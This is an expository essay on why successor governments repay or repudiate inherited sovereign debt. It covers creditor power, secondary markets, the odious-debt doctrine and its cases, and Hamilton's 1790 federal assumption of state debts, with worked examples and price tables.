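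In *Sovereign Debt Without Default Penalties*, Sussman and Guembel state that, in general, a country will pay as long as the median voter would lose from default. Foreign creditors in their model have no power of their own, so they depend on enough local creditors sharing their interest in repayment. When the government doesn't answer to the median voter, the effect of concentrated ownership can reverse. D'Erasmo and Mendoza (2016) find that a government that favors bondholders can sustain more debt as fewer people own it, while one that weighs all citizens equally can sustain less.

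A successor is in much the same position as the younger voters in the model in *The Politics of Intergenerational Redistribution* (Tabellini, 1991), who must help repay debt that the previous generation issued without giving them a say. When both generations vote on repayment, they repay in full any debt within a certain range, even though nothing binds them to. The result depends on differences of wealth within each generation and on the assumption that people care about relatives in the other one. Young people whose parents own bonds side with the old against the rest of the young. March and Weizsäcker (2022) point out that the old can improve their chances of being repaid by coordinating their bond purchases to split the young, and subjects in their laboratory experiment often did so.

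Who buys government bonds also depends on who expects to hold power. In *Political power and the credibility of government debt*, Dixit and Londregan (2000) model people choosing between buying bonds and investing in their own skills. If the groups with the most political power also have the strongest motives to buy bonds, the government's promise to repay becomes credible. A revolution can suddenly undo this by transferring power to people who own no bonds, while the old elite and its foreign lenders still hold them. By this reasoning, a revolutionary government is much more likely to repudiate the debt than one that came to office by election.

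Rulers who care nothing for bondholders may still repay them to keep borrowing. Gelpern and Panizza describe a model by Viral Acharya and Raghuram Rajan in which politicians think only of the near future. These politicians keep paying old debts as long as new loans exceed the payments. They also press the country's banks to hold government bonds, which makes default more damaging for whoever governs next.

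Default damages the economy by reducing bank lending. Suppose that default would save a country 30 it owes to foreigners but wipe out bonds worth 20 held by its own banks. The 20 is no loss to the country as a whole, since taxpayers keep what the banks lose. But if the banks lend 10 for every unit of their own capital, they may have to cut lending by 200. If each unit of lending adds 0.2 to national output, the country loses 40 to save 30. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014) model this trade-off in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*. In their model, banks hold government bonds to have money ready for future investment. Banks in well-run financial systems borrow more against their capital, so default hurts countries with such systems most. When Russia defaulted in 1998, its banks owned large amounts of government debt, and their losses helped bring down the financial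 system.

Gennaioli and colleagues then examine a panel of emerging and developed countries from 1980 to 2005. Private credit fell sharply after governments defaulted, and it fell further in countries where banks held more public debt. Those countries were also less likely to default. The researchers controlled for earlier banking crises and investors' prior fears of default, either of which might have caused the fall in credit. This does not quite prove that the defaults caused it. Still, foreign sanctions or a general loss of confidence would not obviously do more harm where banks own more of the debt, so the pattern favors the explanation that default reduces lending by hurting banks.

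### How resale protects foreign bondholders

If domestic creditors hold the power, a government has reason to pay them and refuse foreigners, but this can be hard to do when bonds can be resold. Broner, Martin and Ventura explain why in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, whose title refers to the markets where investors resell bonds to each other. Suppose everyone expects the government to pay 100 on a bond if a resident owns it and nothing if a foreigner does. The foreigner will sell at any price above zero. A resident who buys at 60 makes 40, so other residents offer 70, then 80, until the price is close to 100. The foreigner gets almost the full value even though the government pays them nothing. By the time payment is due, residents own all the bonds, and default would only move money from some residents to others.

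The residents would be better off as a group if they all refused to buy, because the 100 would then stay in the country. But each of them profits by buying. Their purchases cost the country money after it has borrowed, but they are also why foreigners were willing to lend.

A determined government can interfere with this. It may announce before the bonds change hands that nobody will be paid, although this also wipes out its own citizens' savings. It may use capital controls to stop residents from sending money abroad to buy the bonds. Residents may also lack the cash to buy them all, or a single large bank may do most of the buying and, without competitors, have no reason to raise its bid. Several of these conditions are common after a revolution. A new regime that nationalizes the banks and controls foreign exchange becomes the one large buyer, and few of its supporters will mind if the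 old bonds become worthless.

Broner and colleagues cite evidence that governments which borrowed through both bonds and bank loans defaulted much more often on the loans, which are harder to resell. They also cite a study of recent defaults in which foreign creditors apparently fared no worse than domestic ones. Both findings fit the theory, but both could have other explanations. For example, a loan from a few banks is easier to renegotiate than a bond held by thousands of investors, and a government may treat foreign and domestic creditors alike because its contracts or the courts require it.

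### Who gets paid, and for how long

If successors pay because of creditors' power, they should pay the creditors who hold something they need and pay the others little, even when all the claims are equally valid in law. A government that pays to protect its reputation has less reason to discriminate, since any missed payment could count against it with future lenders. Selective payment by successors, as seen recently in Syria and Venezuela, therefore helps distinguish the two explanations. It should be most visible between different kinds of debt, such as bonds and government loans, because residents and foreigners can sell the same bond to each other, which makes it hard to pay one group and not the other.

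Payment should also follow changes in the creditors' leverage. A successor might ignore a claim for decades, then settle within months because a court has frozen an asset or a foreign government has made recognition conditional on payment. Bond prices can also test this view. If a creditor extracts a settlement by blocking a sale, the value of its claim should rise, and perhaps the value of other claims that could be enforced in the same way. The country's other debts should gain little, whereas a restored reputation would raise their value too.

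On this view, we should expect a successor to pay its domestic creditors if its supporters own the old bonds or if its banks would fail without the money. It can also deliberately turn creditors into supporters, as Hamilton hoped to do by giving the states' bondholders a stake in the American union.

On this view, a successor should stop paying once its creditors lose their leverage. If a creditor releases a frozen asset in return for a promise of installments, a government that wanted only to free the asset has no further reason to pay. Creditors who understand this will insist on immediate cash or on a lasting hold over the debtor, like the claim on customs revenue that Costa Rica's lenders obtained in 1911. By contrast, a government that pays to protect its credit would keep paying as long as it valued new loans.

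The American states that defaulted in the 1840s are hard to explain on this view, since most of them settled with foreign bondholders who had almost no power over them. Anyone who believes that only power makes debtors pay has to show that a refusal would have hurt voters or banks within those states, or else accept that the states settled to protect their reputations.

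## The view that a successor can refuse without lasting harm

A third view is that successors pay largely because lenders and governments have come to expect it. If so, the penalty for refusing depends on convention, and under a different convention a successor could disown at least its worst debts and still borrow.

### Sack's tests for odious debt

The debts with the best claim to such treatment are odious debts, which the jurist Alexander Sack defined in 1927. He thought that debts should normally survive a revolution, because international trade and finance would otherwise break down. He made an exception for a debt that meets three tests:

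1. A despotic government contracted it. Later writers usually take this to mean a government that ruled without the people's consent.
2. The money did not serve the needs or interests of the state.
3. The lenders knew this.

Sack regarded such a debt as the personal debt of the rulers who incurred it, so it lapses when they fall. According to Probe International's *The Doctrine of Odious Debts*, he proposed requiring the new government to prove that the debt was against the public interest and that the lenders knew it. If the lenders then showed an international tribunal that the country had benefited anyway, the successor would owe them for that benefit. For example, if a dictator borrowed 100 and spent 70 on secret police and 30 on a hospital, the successor would owe 30. The economist Alessandro Missale, in *Recensione del Volume*, objects that a loan for a hospital may free tax revenue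 for the police.

*Applied Legal History* (Ludington, Gulati and Brophy, 2010) reports that Sack was neither a former Tsarist minister nor the leading scholar of public debt in his day, although campaigners have presented him as both. It also finds that his first test is missing from the two precedents his supporters usually cite.

One of these is the American refusal in 1898 to take over Cuba's debts after the war with Spain. The American negotiators argued mainly that the debts were Spanish because Spain had issued the bonds, controlled the money and spent part of it on wars in Mexico and Santo Domingo. They also said it would be unjust to make Cubans pay for the suppression of their own rebellions, but they never questioned Spain's right to borrow as Cuba's ruler. When Spain offered to let arbitrators pick out the debts that had paid for improvements in Cuba, President McKinley told his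 negotiators to accept none of them. A country that has just won a war can insist on such terms, so the case is weak evidence that a poorer successor could refuse without lasting harm.

### How lenders could come to expect refusal

A successor can stop paying without a tribunal's permission, but it avoids lasting harm only if future lenders don't hold the refusal against it. Kremer and Jayachandran (2002), in *Odious Debt*, show how that could happen. In their model, a government borrows abroad, and its debt passes to a successor that always acts in the people's interest. If the first government is odious, it steals the money. If the successor refuses to pay, it loses some of its reputation, and creditors seize some of its assets.

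Suppose that the reputation is worth 70 to the successor and the assets are worth 30. The successor will then pay any debt up to 100. Banks expect this, so they will lend 100 to a government that steals the money as readily as to an honest one.

The loss of 30 depends on the courts, but the loss of 70 depends on which repudiations other lenders and investors punish. If they shun every country that repudiates a debt, successors will pay and banks will go on lending to dictators. But a successor can disown a dictator's loans and keep its reputation if they shun only countries that repudiate legitimate debts. Banks that foresee this will lend the dictator at most 30. Each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Kremer and Jayachandran point out that, in theory, investors could just as well follow an arbitrary rule, such as forgiving countries for repudiating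 loans made on Mondays.

The second pattern requires investors to agree on which governments are odious. Each could investigate separately, but this costs money and would have to continue indefinitely. A trusted body that announced its findings would give them all the same list. Even then, a bank that expected other investors to keep punishing every repudiation would have no reason to change its own behavior. Kremer and Jayachandran therefore suggest that creditor countries also stop their courts from enforcing odious debts, and that donors withhold aid from any successor that repays such debts.

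| Situation after the body declares a regime odious | What refusing costs the successor | Most that banks will lend the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Investors punish repudiation anyway | 100 | 100 |
| Investors excuse it | 30 | 30 |
| Investors excuse it, and courts will not enforce the debt | 0 | 0 |
| Investors punish it, courts will not enforce the debt, and donors withhold aid worth 80 from a successor that pays | 70, but paying would cost 80 in aid as well as the debt | 0 |

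In the last row, the successor should refuse to repay, regardless of what investors think, so lending to dictators cannot continue. Banks would foresee the refusal and make no loans, so donors would not have to carry out their threat. The ban would also be harder to evade than a trade embargo, which a few smugglers can undermine. A bank that defied the ban and lent to the dictator would be repaid only if other investors would punish the successor for defaulting.

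Official disapproval that leaves the status of the debt unclear has much less effect. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund cut off aid to Franjo Tudjman's Croatia, partly because the United States, Germany and Britain objected to the state of its democracy. Commercial banks lent his government another $2 billion before he died in December 1999.

### Why the ruling should come before the loan

Kremer and Jayachandran would let the body condemn only future loans. Suppose a bank has already lent 100 to an honest government. If the body then calls that government odious, it moves 100 from the bank to the people. Judges who care more about poor countries than about banks will be tempted to do this, and banks that expect such rulings will stop lending to honest governments. Judges who favor banks will be tempted to uphold a thief's debts instead.

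To put this more exactly, let λₚ be the weight that the body gives to a dollar for the people, and λ_b the weight it gives to a dollar for the banks. Suppose that an honest ruling is worth 1 to the body. By the time it rules, a loan of 1 has grown to R, which is one plus the interest rate. A false ruling moves R from one side to the other, so the body will be honest only if

|λₚ − λ_b| × R ≤ 1

If the body rules before the loan is made, it has no reason to lie, whichever side it favors. Competing banks break even on average, so they lose nothing when a loan does not take place. Calling an honest government odious would deprive its people of a profitable investment and help nobody. Clearing a government that steals the money would burden its people with debt and still earn the banks no profit.

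A body that ruled in advance on which governments are odious might still want to protect an ally or punish an enemy. Kremer and Jayachandran doubt that any such body would blacklist Saudi Arabia or China. They suggest requiring a large majority to condemn a regime, so that most mistakes would merely let a bad government go on borrowing, as it can now. A list of odious governments would also be hard to draw up. Missale, who also prefers rulings in advance, remarks that "most governments are a bit odious" and cites Amnesty International's reports of torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over five years.

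The proposal would not help a successor that has inherited loans nobody condemned in advance. Such a government can only hope lenders will accept its own account of the old regime.

### Competing lenders after 1918

In *It’s time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay their sovereign debt*, the legal scholar Odette Lienau (2014) disputes the assumption that all rational creditors react to a repudiation in the same way. She thinks some would still lend to a state that had repudiated its debts. Her main example is Soviet Russia, which repudiated the Tsar's debts in 1918. She argues that economists have misread the case by looking only at data on bond issues. Letters between banks and governments show that newer American banks were interested in lending to the Soviets because they wanted to compete with established European financiers.

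Lienau attributes the stricter practice of later decades to changes in who was lending. After the Second World War, public lenders such as the new World Bank led the revival of international credit, and the Bank insisted on the repayment of old debts. When private banks returned to lending in the 1970s, they did so in syndicates, groups of banks that share a loan, which made it harder for any one bank to judge a borrower differently from the rest. In the debt crises that followed, the banks, the International Monetary Fund and the US Treasury dealt with debtors jointly. On this account, refusing should harm a successor least when lenders compete for its business and differ politically.

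Nicaragua faced those united lenders after its revolution in 1979. Its new leader, Daniel Ortega, told the United Nations that the country would repudiate the debts of the dictator Anastasio Somoza. According to Kremer and Jayachandran, his government reconsidered when its Cuban allies advised against alienating the capitalist countries. Cuba was speaking from experience, having repudiated its own debts in 1960.

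Missale's essay reviews Lienau's book, and this harm is his main objection to it. He accepts that politics did more than financial markets to isolate Soviet Russia, Communist China and Cuba, but he considers the harm to them undeniable. In the Soviet case, the American government prevented interested banks from lending. It makes little difference to a successor that needs money whether bankers or diplomats block the loan. The distinction does matter for the theory, because the lack of American loans does not prove that lenders saw the repudiation as a bad sign.

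The bankers' interest in lending does not prove the opposite, either. A bank that lost nothing on the old bonds and hopes to take business from its rivals may lend to a government it distrusts if the loan is short or the interest rate is high. Lienau has good evidence that creditors disagreed, but to show that refusal did little lasting harm, she would also need evidence that they were ready to lend on ordinary terms.

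In her own account of the Soviet case, quoted by Gill, the regime's insistence on principle "proved to be extremely costly". Some foreign creditors were willing to restructure the debts or invest in Russia again, and the Soviets might have kept their cooperation by claiming they could not pay. Successors can often negotiate a settlement, so they should compare repudiation with that option as well as with payment in full.

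### The Tinoco arbitration

Lienau's other main example from this period, Costa Rica, went better for the debtor. Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, seized power in January 1917 and left the country in August 1919. Shortly before he fell, the Royal Bank of Canada paid him and his brother $200,000 in exchange for a claim on the government. Tinoco's half was for the expenses of a trip abroad, and his brother's half was supposed to cover four years' salary and costs as minister to Italy. The restored government annulled the Tinoco regime's contracts in 1920. Britain took up the bank's claim, and the two countries asked William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, to decide it.

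In his award, published in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), Taft rejected the argument that Tinoco's government could not bind its successors. He reasoned that Tinoco had ruled peacefully for two years and that it did not matter whether he had come to power lawfully. The bank lost because it knew that Tinoco and his brother would use the money for themselves. Even so, Taft ordered Costa Rica to give the bank a $100,000 mortgage that the government had obtained from the brother's estate, which gave the bank a claim to half of what it had paid out. He also ruled against a British-owned oil company, but only because its concession breached Tinoco's own constitution.

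Ludington and colleagues point out that the award thus supports Sack's second and third tests but not his first. Lienau (2007), in *Who is the "Sovereign" in Sovereign Debt?*, reads the award as taking a middle position, based on the rule of law, between a theory that accepts whoever is in control and one that requires popular consent.

The case also shows how hard it would be to label regimes in advance. Tinoco took power in a coup, then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259. A committee of the restored government, which wanted him indicted, admitted that "the country applauded". The United States never recognized his government, but at first it also refused to recognize the next one for much the same reasons.

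Costa Rica's success is weak evidence that a successor can refuse a debt without lasting harm. The sum was small, the bank was plainly at fault, and Costa Rica let a conservative foreign judge decide the matter, which a government intent on defying its creditors would be unlikely to do. Other banks could conclude that they should not hand cash to a president who is about to flee. They would have had much more to worry about if Costa Rica had disowned the bonds of several past governments.

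### South Africa and Iraq

The governments that succeeded apartheid and Saddam Hussein had strong moral grounds for refusing much larger debts. South Africa's white government borrowed from private banks through the 1980s while spending a large share of its budget on the army, the police and other means of repressing the black majority. In 1989 banks rescheduled $8 billion of the country's debt, although opponents of apartheid had urged them to demand harsher terms. The Archbishop of Cape Town later campaigned to have the apartheid-era debt written off as odious, and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission took a similar view.

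South Africa's new government did not repudiate the apartheid-era debt. In September 1993, as apartheid was ending, Nelson Mandela called on the world to normalize economic relations with the country. Three days later, the finance minister told an investor conference in New York that South Africa would repay its debt. Mandela's government, elected the following year, therefore inherited both the loans and a recent promise to repay them. Kremer and Jayachandran infer that the new leaders wanted a reputation for playing by the rules of capitalism and feared that repudiation would deter foreign investors. This fits Cole and Kehoe's idea that distrust spreads beyond the loan market, since repudiation could discourage a company from building a factory even if it had never held any of the old debt.

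South Africa's decision to pay is good evidence of what its leaders feared, but not of what would have happened if they had refused. Leaders who believe that investors punish every repudiation will pay, so their decisions don't test that belief.

Iraq's new government also negotiated, and Missale puts the resulting haircut at almost 90%. He thinks this was probably better than Iraq could have done by repudiating selected debts. Suppose Iraq owed 100, of which 60 was odious. Repudiating the 60 would leave it paying 40, whereas a 90% haircut on everything would leave it paying 10. Selective repudiation would have been cheaper only if more than nine-tenths of the debt was odious, and under Sack's procedure Iraq would have had to prove that it was.

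The official basis for this reduction was what Iraq could afford to pay. There was no formal finding that the debts were odious, and the American Treasury would not accept that argument. The threat of repudiation may still have helped, because creditors who feared a precedent had reason to give up 90% of their claims on grounds of hardship rather than see Iraq reject the debts on principle. But Iraq also had the support of the United States, which had little of its own money at stake and pressed other creditors to be generous. Few successors have such a patron, so others with an equally good moral case might get much less.

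### What lenders learn from a refusal on principle

The dispute is about whether a successor that repudiates a debt on principle reveals how it will treat its own loans. Lienau, as Gill quotes her, thinks lenders are politically astute enough to see that some defaults "may have little bearing on future debt repayments". A government that rejects its predecessor's debts on moral grounds may be scrupulous about repaying what it borrows itself. The Soviet government, for example, had a good record on its own debts.

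The trouble is that an unreliable government can give the same justification. Suppose that half of all new governments are reliable, and that unreliable ones repudiate every debt they can call odious. If reliable governments do so as well, lenders learn nothing from a repudiation and still put the chance that the government is reliable at 50%. But if only one reliable government in five dares to repudiate, the chance falls to

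(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

Repudiation looks bad partly because reliable governments avoid it for fear of how it will look. This helps explain why Kremer and Jayachandran's model has more than one equilibrium. If a trusted body had condemned the debt in advance, more of the reliable governments would refuse to pay it, and each refusal would do less damage.

Lenders can also look at which debts a successor rejects. A successor that keeps repaying the old regime's power station loans and refuses only its arms loans gives up money that an opportunist would have kept. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, disowned all the Tsar's foreign loans, on the principle that a revolutionary government need not honor the obligations of the one it replaced.

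A lender could accept that principle as sincere and still charge the new government more, because whoever overthrew that government could use the same principle to refuse its debts. If lenders see a one-in-ten chance of another revolution before a bond falls due, and expect the next rulers to follow the precedent and pay nothing, they will offer a tenth less for the bond, even if they trust the present government completely. A successor can avoid most of this cost by refusing only debts that meet Sack's tests, provided lenders expect later governments to apply the same tests honestly.

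## The United States in 1790: federal assumption of state debts

The American war debts had paid for independence, so nobody could plausibly call them odious. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, described them as "the price of liberty". But most of them were in default when George Washington's government took office in 1789, and the new government had a legal duty to honor only some of them.

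### Federal debts and state debts

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress borrowed from France, Spain and Dutch investors. It also paid many American soldiers and suppliers with certificates promising later payment. In 1790 Hamilton put this debt at about $54 million, including $11.7 million owed to foreigners. The thirteen states had borrowed separately, and he estimated their debts at about $25 million. Sargent (2011), in *United States then, Europe now*, estimates that the federal and state debts totaled about 40% of a year's national output.

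Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not levy taxes. *Fiscal Discriminations in Three Wars* (Hall and Sargent, 2013) reports that Congress owed $2 million in interest in 1784 and took in $723,000. Congress twice asked for the power to tax imports. Each time twelve states agreed and one refused, which was enough to block the change. Congress kept up its payments to the Dutch, fell behind with France, and gave its domestic creditors more paper promises, called indents, instead of interest.

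The Constitution transferred the power to tax imports from the states to the new federal government. Article VI declared that the Confederation's debts were "as valid" against the new government as they had been against the old one. This obliged the government to recognize the debts but set no date or terms for paying them.

Article VI did not mention the states' debts. In his *Speech to Congress on Debt* of April 22, 1790, James Madison recalled that someone at the Constitutional Convention had proposed taking them over, but the delegates had not written this into the text. Congress could therefore have left these debts with the states but chose to assume them.

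### Hamilton's reasons for paying

Hamilton argued for both kinds of payment in his *First Report on Public Credit*, which he sent to Congress in January 1790. He began by arguing that even the richest nations need loans in wartime, and that America had little capital of its own. A country with doubtful credit pays extra on every loan and on everything it buys on credit. In *Alexander Hamilton's Market Based Debt Reduction Plan*, Garber (1991) traces this concern to Hamilton's service as Washington's aide, when he saw the army nearly dissolve because it could not buy supplies on credit.

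Hamilton also thought that good faith was a moral duty, and that this was a stronger reason to pay than expediency. He expected the whole economy to benefit. If people trusted the government's bonds, merchants would accept them in payment almost like coin. The extra money would lower interest rates and help raise the price of land, which had fallen by a quarter to a half in most states since the Revolution.

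These arguments apply most directly to the Confederation's own debts. A Dutch banker who had lent to Congress had no reason to feel cheated if Congress left South Carolina to pay its own creditors. For the state debts, Hamilton relied mainly on arguments about taxes and politics. Someone would have to pay these debts in any case, he wrote, so assumption would not increase Americans' total taxes. It would stop the Union and the states from competing to tax the same few goods. The states had also lost their import duties, so their creditors were likely to fare worse than the Union's and to resent it. If one government paid everyone on similar terms, all the creditors would have the same interest and support the taxes that paid them.

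Hamilton mainly hoped that assumption would attach an influential group to the new government. That motive is closer to the theory that domestic creditors protect a debt than to the theory that payment impresses future lenders, although he also said that discontented state creditors could damage federal credit.

### Soldiers, speculators and Madison's compromise

Many soldiers had sold their certificates for a fraction of face value because they needed cash. If the government paid the full amount, the buyers would make a large profit, and the soldiers would pay taxes toward it.

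On February 11, Madison proposed to divide payment between the present holders of the certificates and the original holders. In his speech, reproduced in NC State University's *Excerpts on Public Credit* (2021), he accepted that paying the present holders nothing would be fatal to public credit. He would give them the highest price the certificates had reached in the market, and the original holders would get the rest. Suppose a soldier had sold a $100 certificate for $15 and the highest market price had been $50. The buyer and the soldier would each receive $50. Under Hamilton's plan, the buyer would have the whole claim.

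Under Madison's plan, the government would still have owed the full $100, so it would have saved nothing. Some newspapers favored a cheaper version, in which buyers would get the market price and sellers would get nothing. Madison wanted to honor the whole debt and disagreed with Hamilton about who had the right to it.

Hamilton replied that the government had promised to pay the first holder or anyone to whom he sold the certificate. The buyer had paid the going price and taken a risk, since repayment depended on "little less than a revolution in government". The soldier had a fair complaint, but it was against the government for not paying him on time. Officials also could not sort out who deserved compensation, because some people had sold from need, others had lost faith in the government or seen a better investment, and some had sold their certificates and later bought others.

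He also argued that discrimination would make bonds harder to sell in the future. If a bond will pay $100, but a buyer sees one chance in four that the government will later cut his payment to $50 because he bought it cheaply, he can expect $87.50 on average and will offer less for the bond. A soldier who later needs to sell his bond for cash will therefore get less for it, even though the rule was meant to protect soldiers.

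William Smith of South Carolina called Madison's plan an ex post facto law because it would punish purchases that Congress had permitted and encouraged, according to the debate record in *Domestic Debt*. Madison had earlier favored treating all holders alike, but the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Compromise of 1790* reports that he now thought the scale of speculation had changed the question. That scale was disputed. George Washington University's *Birth of the Nation* states that most certificates had left their original owners by 1790, while Hamilton, who had an obvious interest in a low figure, later doubted that buyers had held even a third of the debt when Congress took up the matter. The House rejected Madison's plan on February 22 by 36 votes to 13.

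### The states that had already paid

Assumption was much harder to pass because states that had repaid their war debts would have to help repay those of other states. Suppose two equally rich states each borrowed $10 million for the war, and one has repaid it all while the other has repaid nothing. If the Union takes over the remaining $10 million and taxes both states equally, the first will have paid $15 million in all and the second $5 million. Virginia was in roughly the first state's position. Madison told the House that Virginians would bear about $3 million of state debt without assumption and about $5 million with it.

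He also rejected the claim that the state debts had always been debts of the Union. If they had been, he argued, so had the certificates that states had already bought back and were holding in their treasuries, and the Union should compensate those states too.

In response, Hamilton proposed charging each state for the debts the Union assumed on its behalf. A general settlement of war accounts would later show which states had contributed more or less than their share. In the example, the second state would eventually owe the first 5. Virginians wanted this settlement before assumption. As Teaching American History's *From Bullets to Ballots* explains, they feared the Union would pay out their taxes now and then fail to recover the money from states that turned out to owe it.

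Supporters also argued that the Union had taken the states' best source of revenue and should take the debts that went with it. Sargent likewise sees assumption as the completion of a bargain that began at the Convention. If he is right, assumption was less generous than it looks. Madison replied that New Hampshire would contribute about a hundredth of the import duties, although its fair share of federal costs was about a twentieth, and that the New England states together would contribute about a sixth instead of a quarter. In his view, the states pressing hardest for relief had thus already gained from the new tax system and could use the savings to pay their own creditors.

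The House removed assumption from the funding bill on April 12 by 31 to 29. George Washington University's *The Compromise of 1790* reports that prominent men in both North and South began to doubt that the Union would last.

### The bargain over the capital

Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote the best-known account of what happened next. In his *Memorandum on the Compromise of 1790*, which he probably wrote two years later, he describes meeting Hamilton outside the president's door. Hamilton looked "sombre, haggard, and dejected" and told him that the New England states would not stay in the Union without assumption. Jefferson invited Hamilton and Madison to dinner the next day.

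Madison agreed to let the question return to the House. He would still vote against assumption but would not fight it hard. To make assumption easier for the southern states to accept, the three men agreed that the permanent capital should move to the Potomac. Two members whose districts lay on the river, Alexander White and Richard Bland Lee, changed their votes. Hamilton was to win over Pennsylvania by making Philadelphia the temporary capital. According to *What Hamilton Got Right on Debt* (Hill, 2024), the southern states were also to get favorable treatment in the settlement of accounts.

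Jefferson had turned against Hamilton by the time he wrote his account, and he probably got some details wrong, but historians generally accept its outline. Two changed votes would have been just enough to reverse the result of April 12.

### What the holder of $100 received

The Funding Act of August 4, 1790 offered to exchange the old domestic debts for three kinds of new bonds, then called stock. One paid 6% a year, another, the deferred stock, paid nothing for ten years and 6% after that, and the third paid 3%. None had a fixed date for repaying the principal.

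The table shows what a creditor received for each $100 of face value. The last two columns use the market prices that Garber collected.

| Old claim of $100 | New bonds | Yearly interest at first | Yearly interest after ten years | Market value, Nov. 10, 1790 | Market value, Jan. 1, 1791 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal certificate, principal | $66.67 at 6%, $33.33 deferred | $4.00 | $6.00 | $55.42 | $72.50 |
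| Unpaid federal interest | $100 at 3% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $35.42 | $42.50 |
| State debt | $44.44 at 6%, $22.22 deferred, $33.33 at 3% | $3.67 | $5.00 | $48.76 | $62.50 |
| Continental paper money | $0.67 at 6%, $0.33 deferred | $0.04 | $0.06 | $0.55 | $0.72 |

Holders of certificates and state debt received a new dollar of bonds for each old dollar they were owed, but Garber shows that the bonds were worth much less than their face value. He estimates that a typical $100 certificate carried another $47.60 in unpaid interest. The bonds that replaced this $147.60 would have sold for $72.28 in November 1790, or 49 cents on the dollar, and for 63 cents on the dollar at the start of 1791. He concludes that Hamilton's plan resembled the Brady plan, under which the American Treasury helped indebted countries reduce their bank debts two centuries later. Mexico's creditors received bonds worth about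 41 cents on the dollar in 1990.

A low market price can reflect poor terms or doubt about whether the borrower will keep to them. If lenders had fully trusted the new government and required a return of 6%, the usual rate on the old debt, the 6% stock would have been worth its face value, the deferred stock about 56% of it and the 3% stock half. The package for the typical certificate would have been worth about $109, a haircut of 26%, and the haircut on state debt would have been almost the same. Roughly half of the 51% loss in November was therefore due to the terms, and the rest to doubts about payment or to a higher required return. Most of those doubts had gone by January 1792, when the same package would have sold for about 91 cents on the dollar.

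Hamilton insisted that the exchange was voluntary. But creditors who kept their old certificates were promised interest only for 1791, with no provision for the principal or the arrears. Garber thinks this effectively forced creditors to accept the exchange. *Hamilton's Menu Approach to Debt Resolution* (2011) points out that Hamilton had originally proposed letting creditors choose among several reduced repayments. Congress instead adopted a single scheme. By the end of 1794, creditors had exchanged 98% of the domestic debt.

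Congress also capped the amount of state debt it would assume. It authorized $21.5 million in new bonds, about 81% of what Hamilton thought the states owed, and gave each state a quota. Creditors of Massachusetts, Rhode Island and South Carolina offered more debt than those states' quotas allowed, so they received proportionally less. Creditors of the other states offered less than the quotas allowed, and the Union assumed about $18.2 million in total.

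Foreign creditors did better, though not all of them received full value. The government paid the Dutch on time. Between 1790 and 1792, it repaid about two-thirds of its debt to France in French money that was rapidly losing value. Hamilton promised a fair allowance for the depreciation, but France apparently never received one for those payments. Garber calculates that France recovered about 80% of what it was owed in silver.

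The holders of Continental paper money lost almost everything. Congress had issued about $200 million of it to finance the war, and some notes carried a printed promise of silver dollars. *The Net Asset Position of the U.S. National Government, 1784-1802* (Grubb 2005) estimates that $80.5 million was still outstanding in 1790. Hamilton suggested redeeming it at 40 to 1, the official rate since 1780, but Congress chose 100 to 1. Holders exchanged only about $6 million on those terms, and the rest eventually became worthless.

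Grubb remarks that the arguments for paying the bonds, including Article VI, seem to apply equally to the Continental paper money. A sense of legal duty cannot explain why Congress paid very little on this debt, which the Constitution declared valid, but took on state debts that the Constitution did not mention.

### How prices moved

Garber's newspaper prices show when investors became more hopeful. All prices are in dollars per $100 of face value, and those for state debt cover North and South Carolina.

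| Date | Event | Federal certificates | State debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1788 | States still debating the Constitution | 11.66 | |
| January 1789 | New government about to take office | 20.83 | |
| December 1789 | A month before Hamilton's report | 32.50 | |
| March 5, 1790 | House has rejected discrimination | 40.00 | |
| April 9, 1790 | Three days before the House rejects assumption | 35.00 | |
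| May 1, 1790 | Assumption still blocked | 36.25 | 10.00 |
| July 2, 1790 | Funding Act not yet passed | 41.67 | |
| August 6, 1790 | Two days after the Funding Act | 52.50 | |
| October 2, 1790 | Exchange under way | 60.83 | 40.00 |
| January 1, 1791 | | 75.00 | 62.50 |
| January 4, 1792 | | 102.50 | |

State debt gained the most after the act, as one would expect once a richer debtor had agreed to pay it.

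Federal certificates had nearly tripled in price before Hamilton published his report. Speculators may have guessed what he would recommend, but they were also reacting to the federal government's new power to collect taxes.

### Reputation, tariffs and land

America then found it easier to borrow, as it should have if Hamilton was right about reputation. A Dutch loan in 1784 had cost it 6.65% a year, including commissions and bonuses. In early 1791, Hamilton's agent in Europe reported that American 5% bonds were trading in Amsterdam at almost face value, close to the price of Russian bonds, and that new ones would sell at face value. By 1794, some American bonds were selling in Europe at 10% above face value.

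But Congress had never missed a payment to the Dutch, so while they had reason to revise their opinion of its income, they had less reason than others to doubt its honesty. In October 1787, Madison wrote to Jefferson that the government's finances were so poor that any new loan would look like deliberate deception.

Sargent puts most weight on this change in income. In his account, a government's debt is worth the present value of the surpluses it will have available to pay its creditors. A constant surplus of s a year is worth s ÷ r, where r is the rate of return lenders require. Under the Articles, s was close to zero. Hamilton's report budgeted $2.24 million a year for interest, mostly from import duties. At 6%, that stream is worth about $37 million, or 69 cents for each dollar of the $54 million the Confederation owed.

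This fits both the rise in prices before 1790 and what happened later. The Treasury kept paying interest to British bondholders throughout the War of 1812, even after British troops had burned its building. But a quarter of a century of reliable payment did not give the country the cheap war loans that Hamilton had hoped for. The government had to sell its bonds at discounts of 12% in 1813 and 20% in 1814. Hall and Sargent attribute this to resistance to the war in the Northeast and to the lack of a convincing source of revenue, since the government had dismantled its internal taxes and the war had cut its customs receipts.

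Still, a tax power reassures lenders only if they expect the government to use it to pay them. Washington and Hamilton gave lenders some evidence that it would by avoiding a trade conflict with Britain. Duties on British goods provided much of the customs revenue, and Sargent argues that the two men tolerated British discrimination against American ships partly to protect that revenue.

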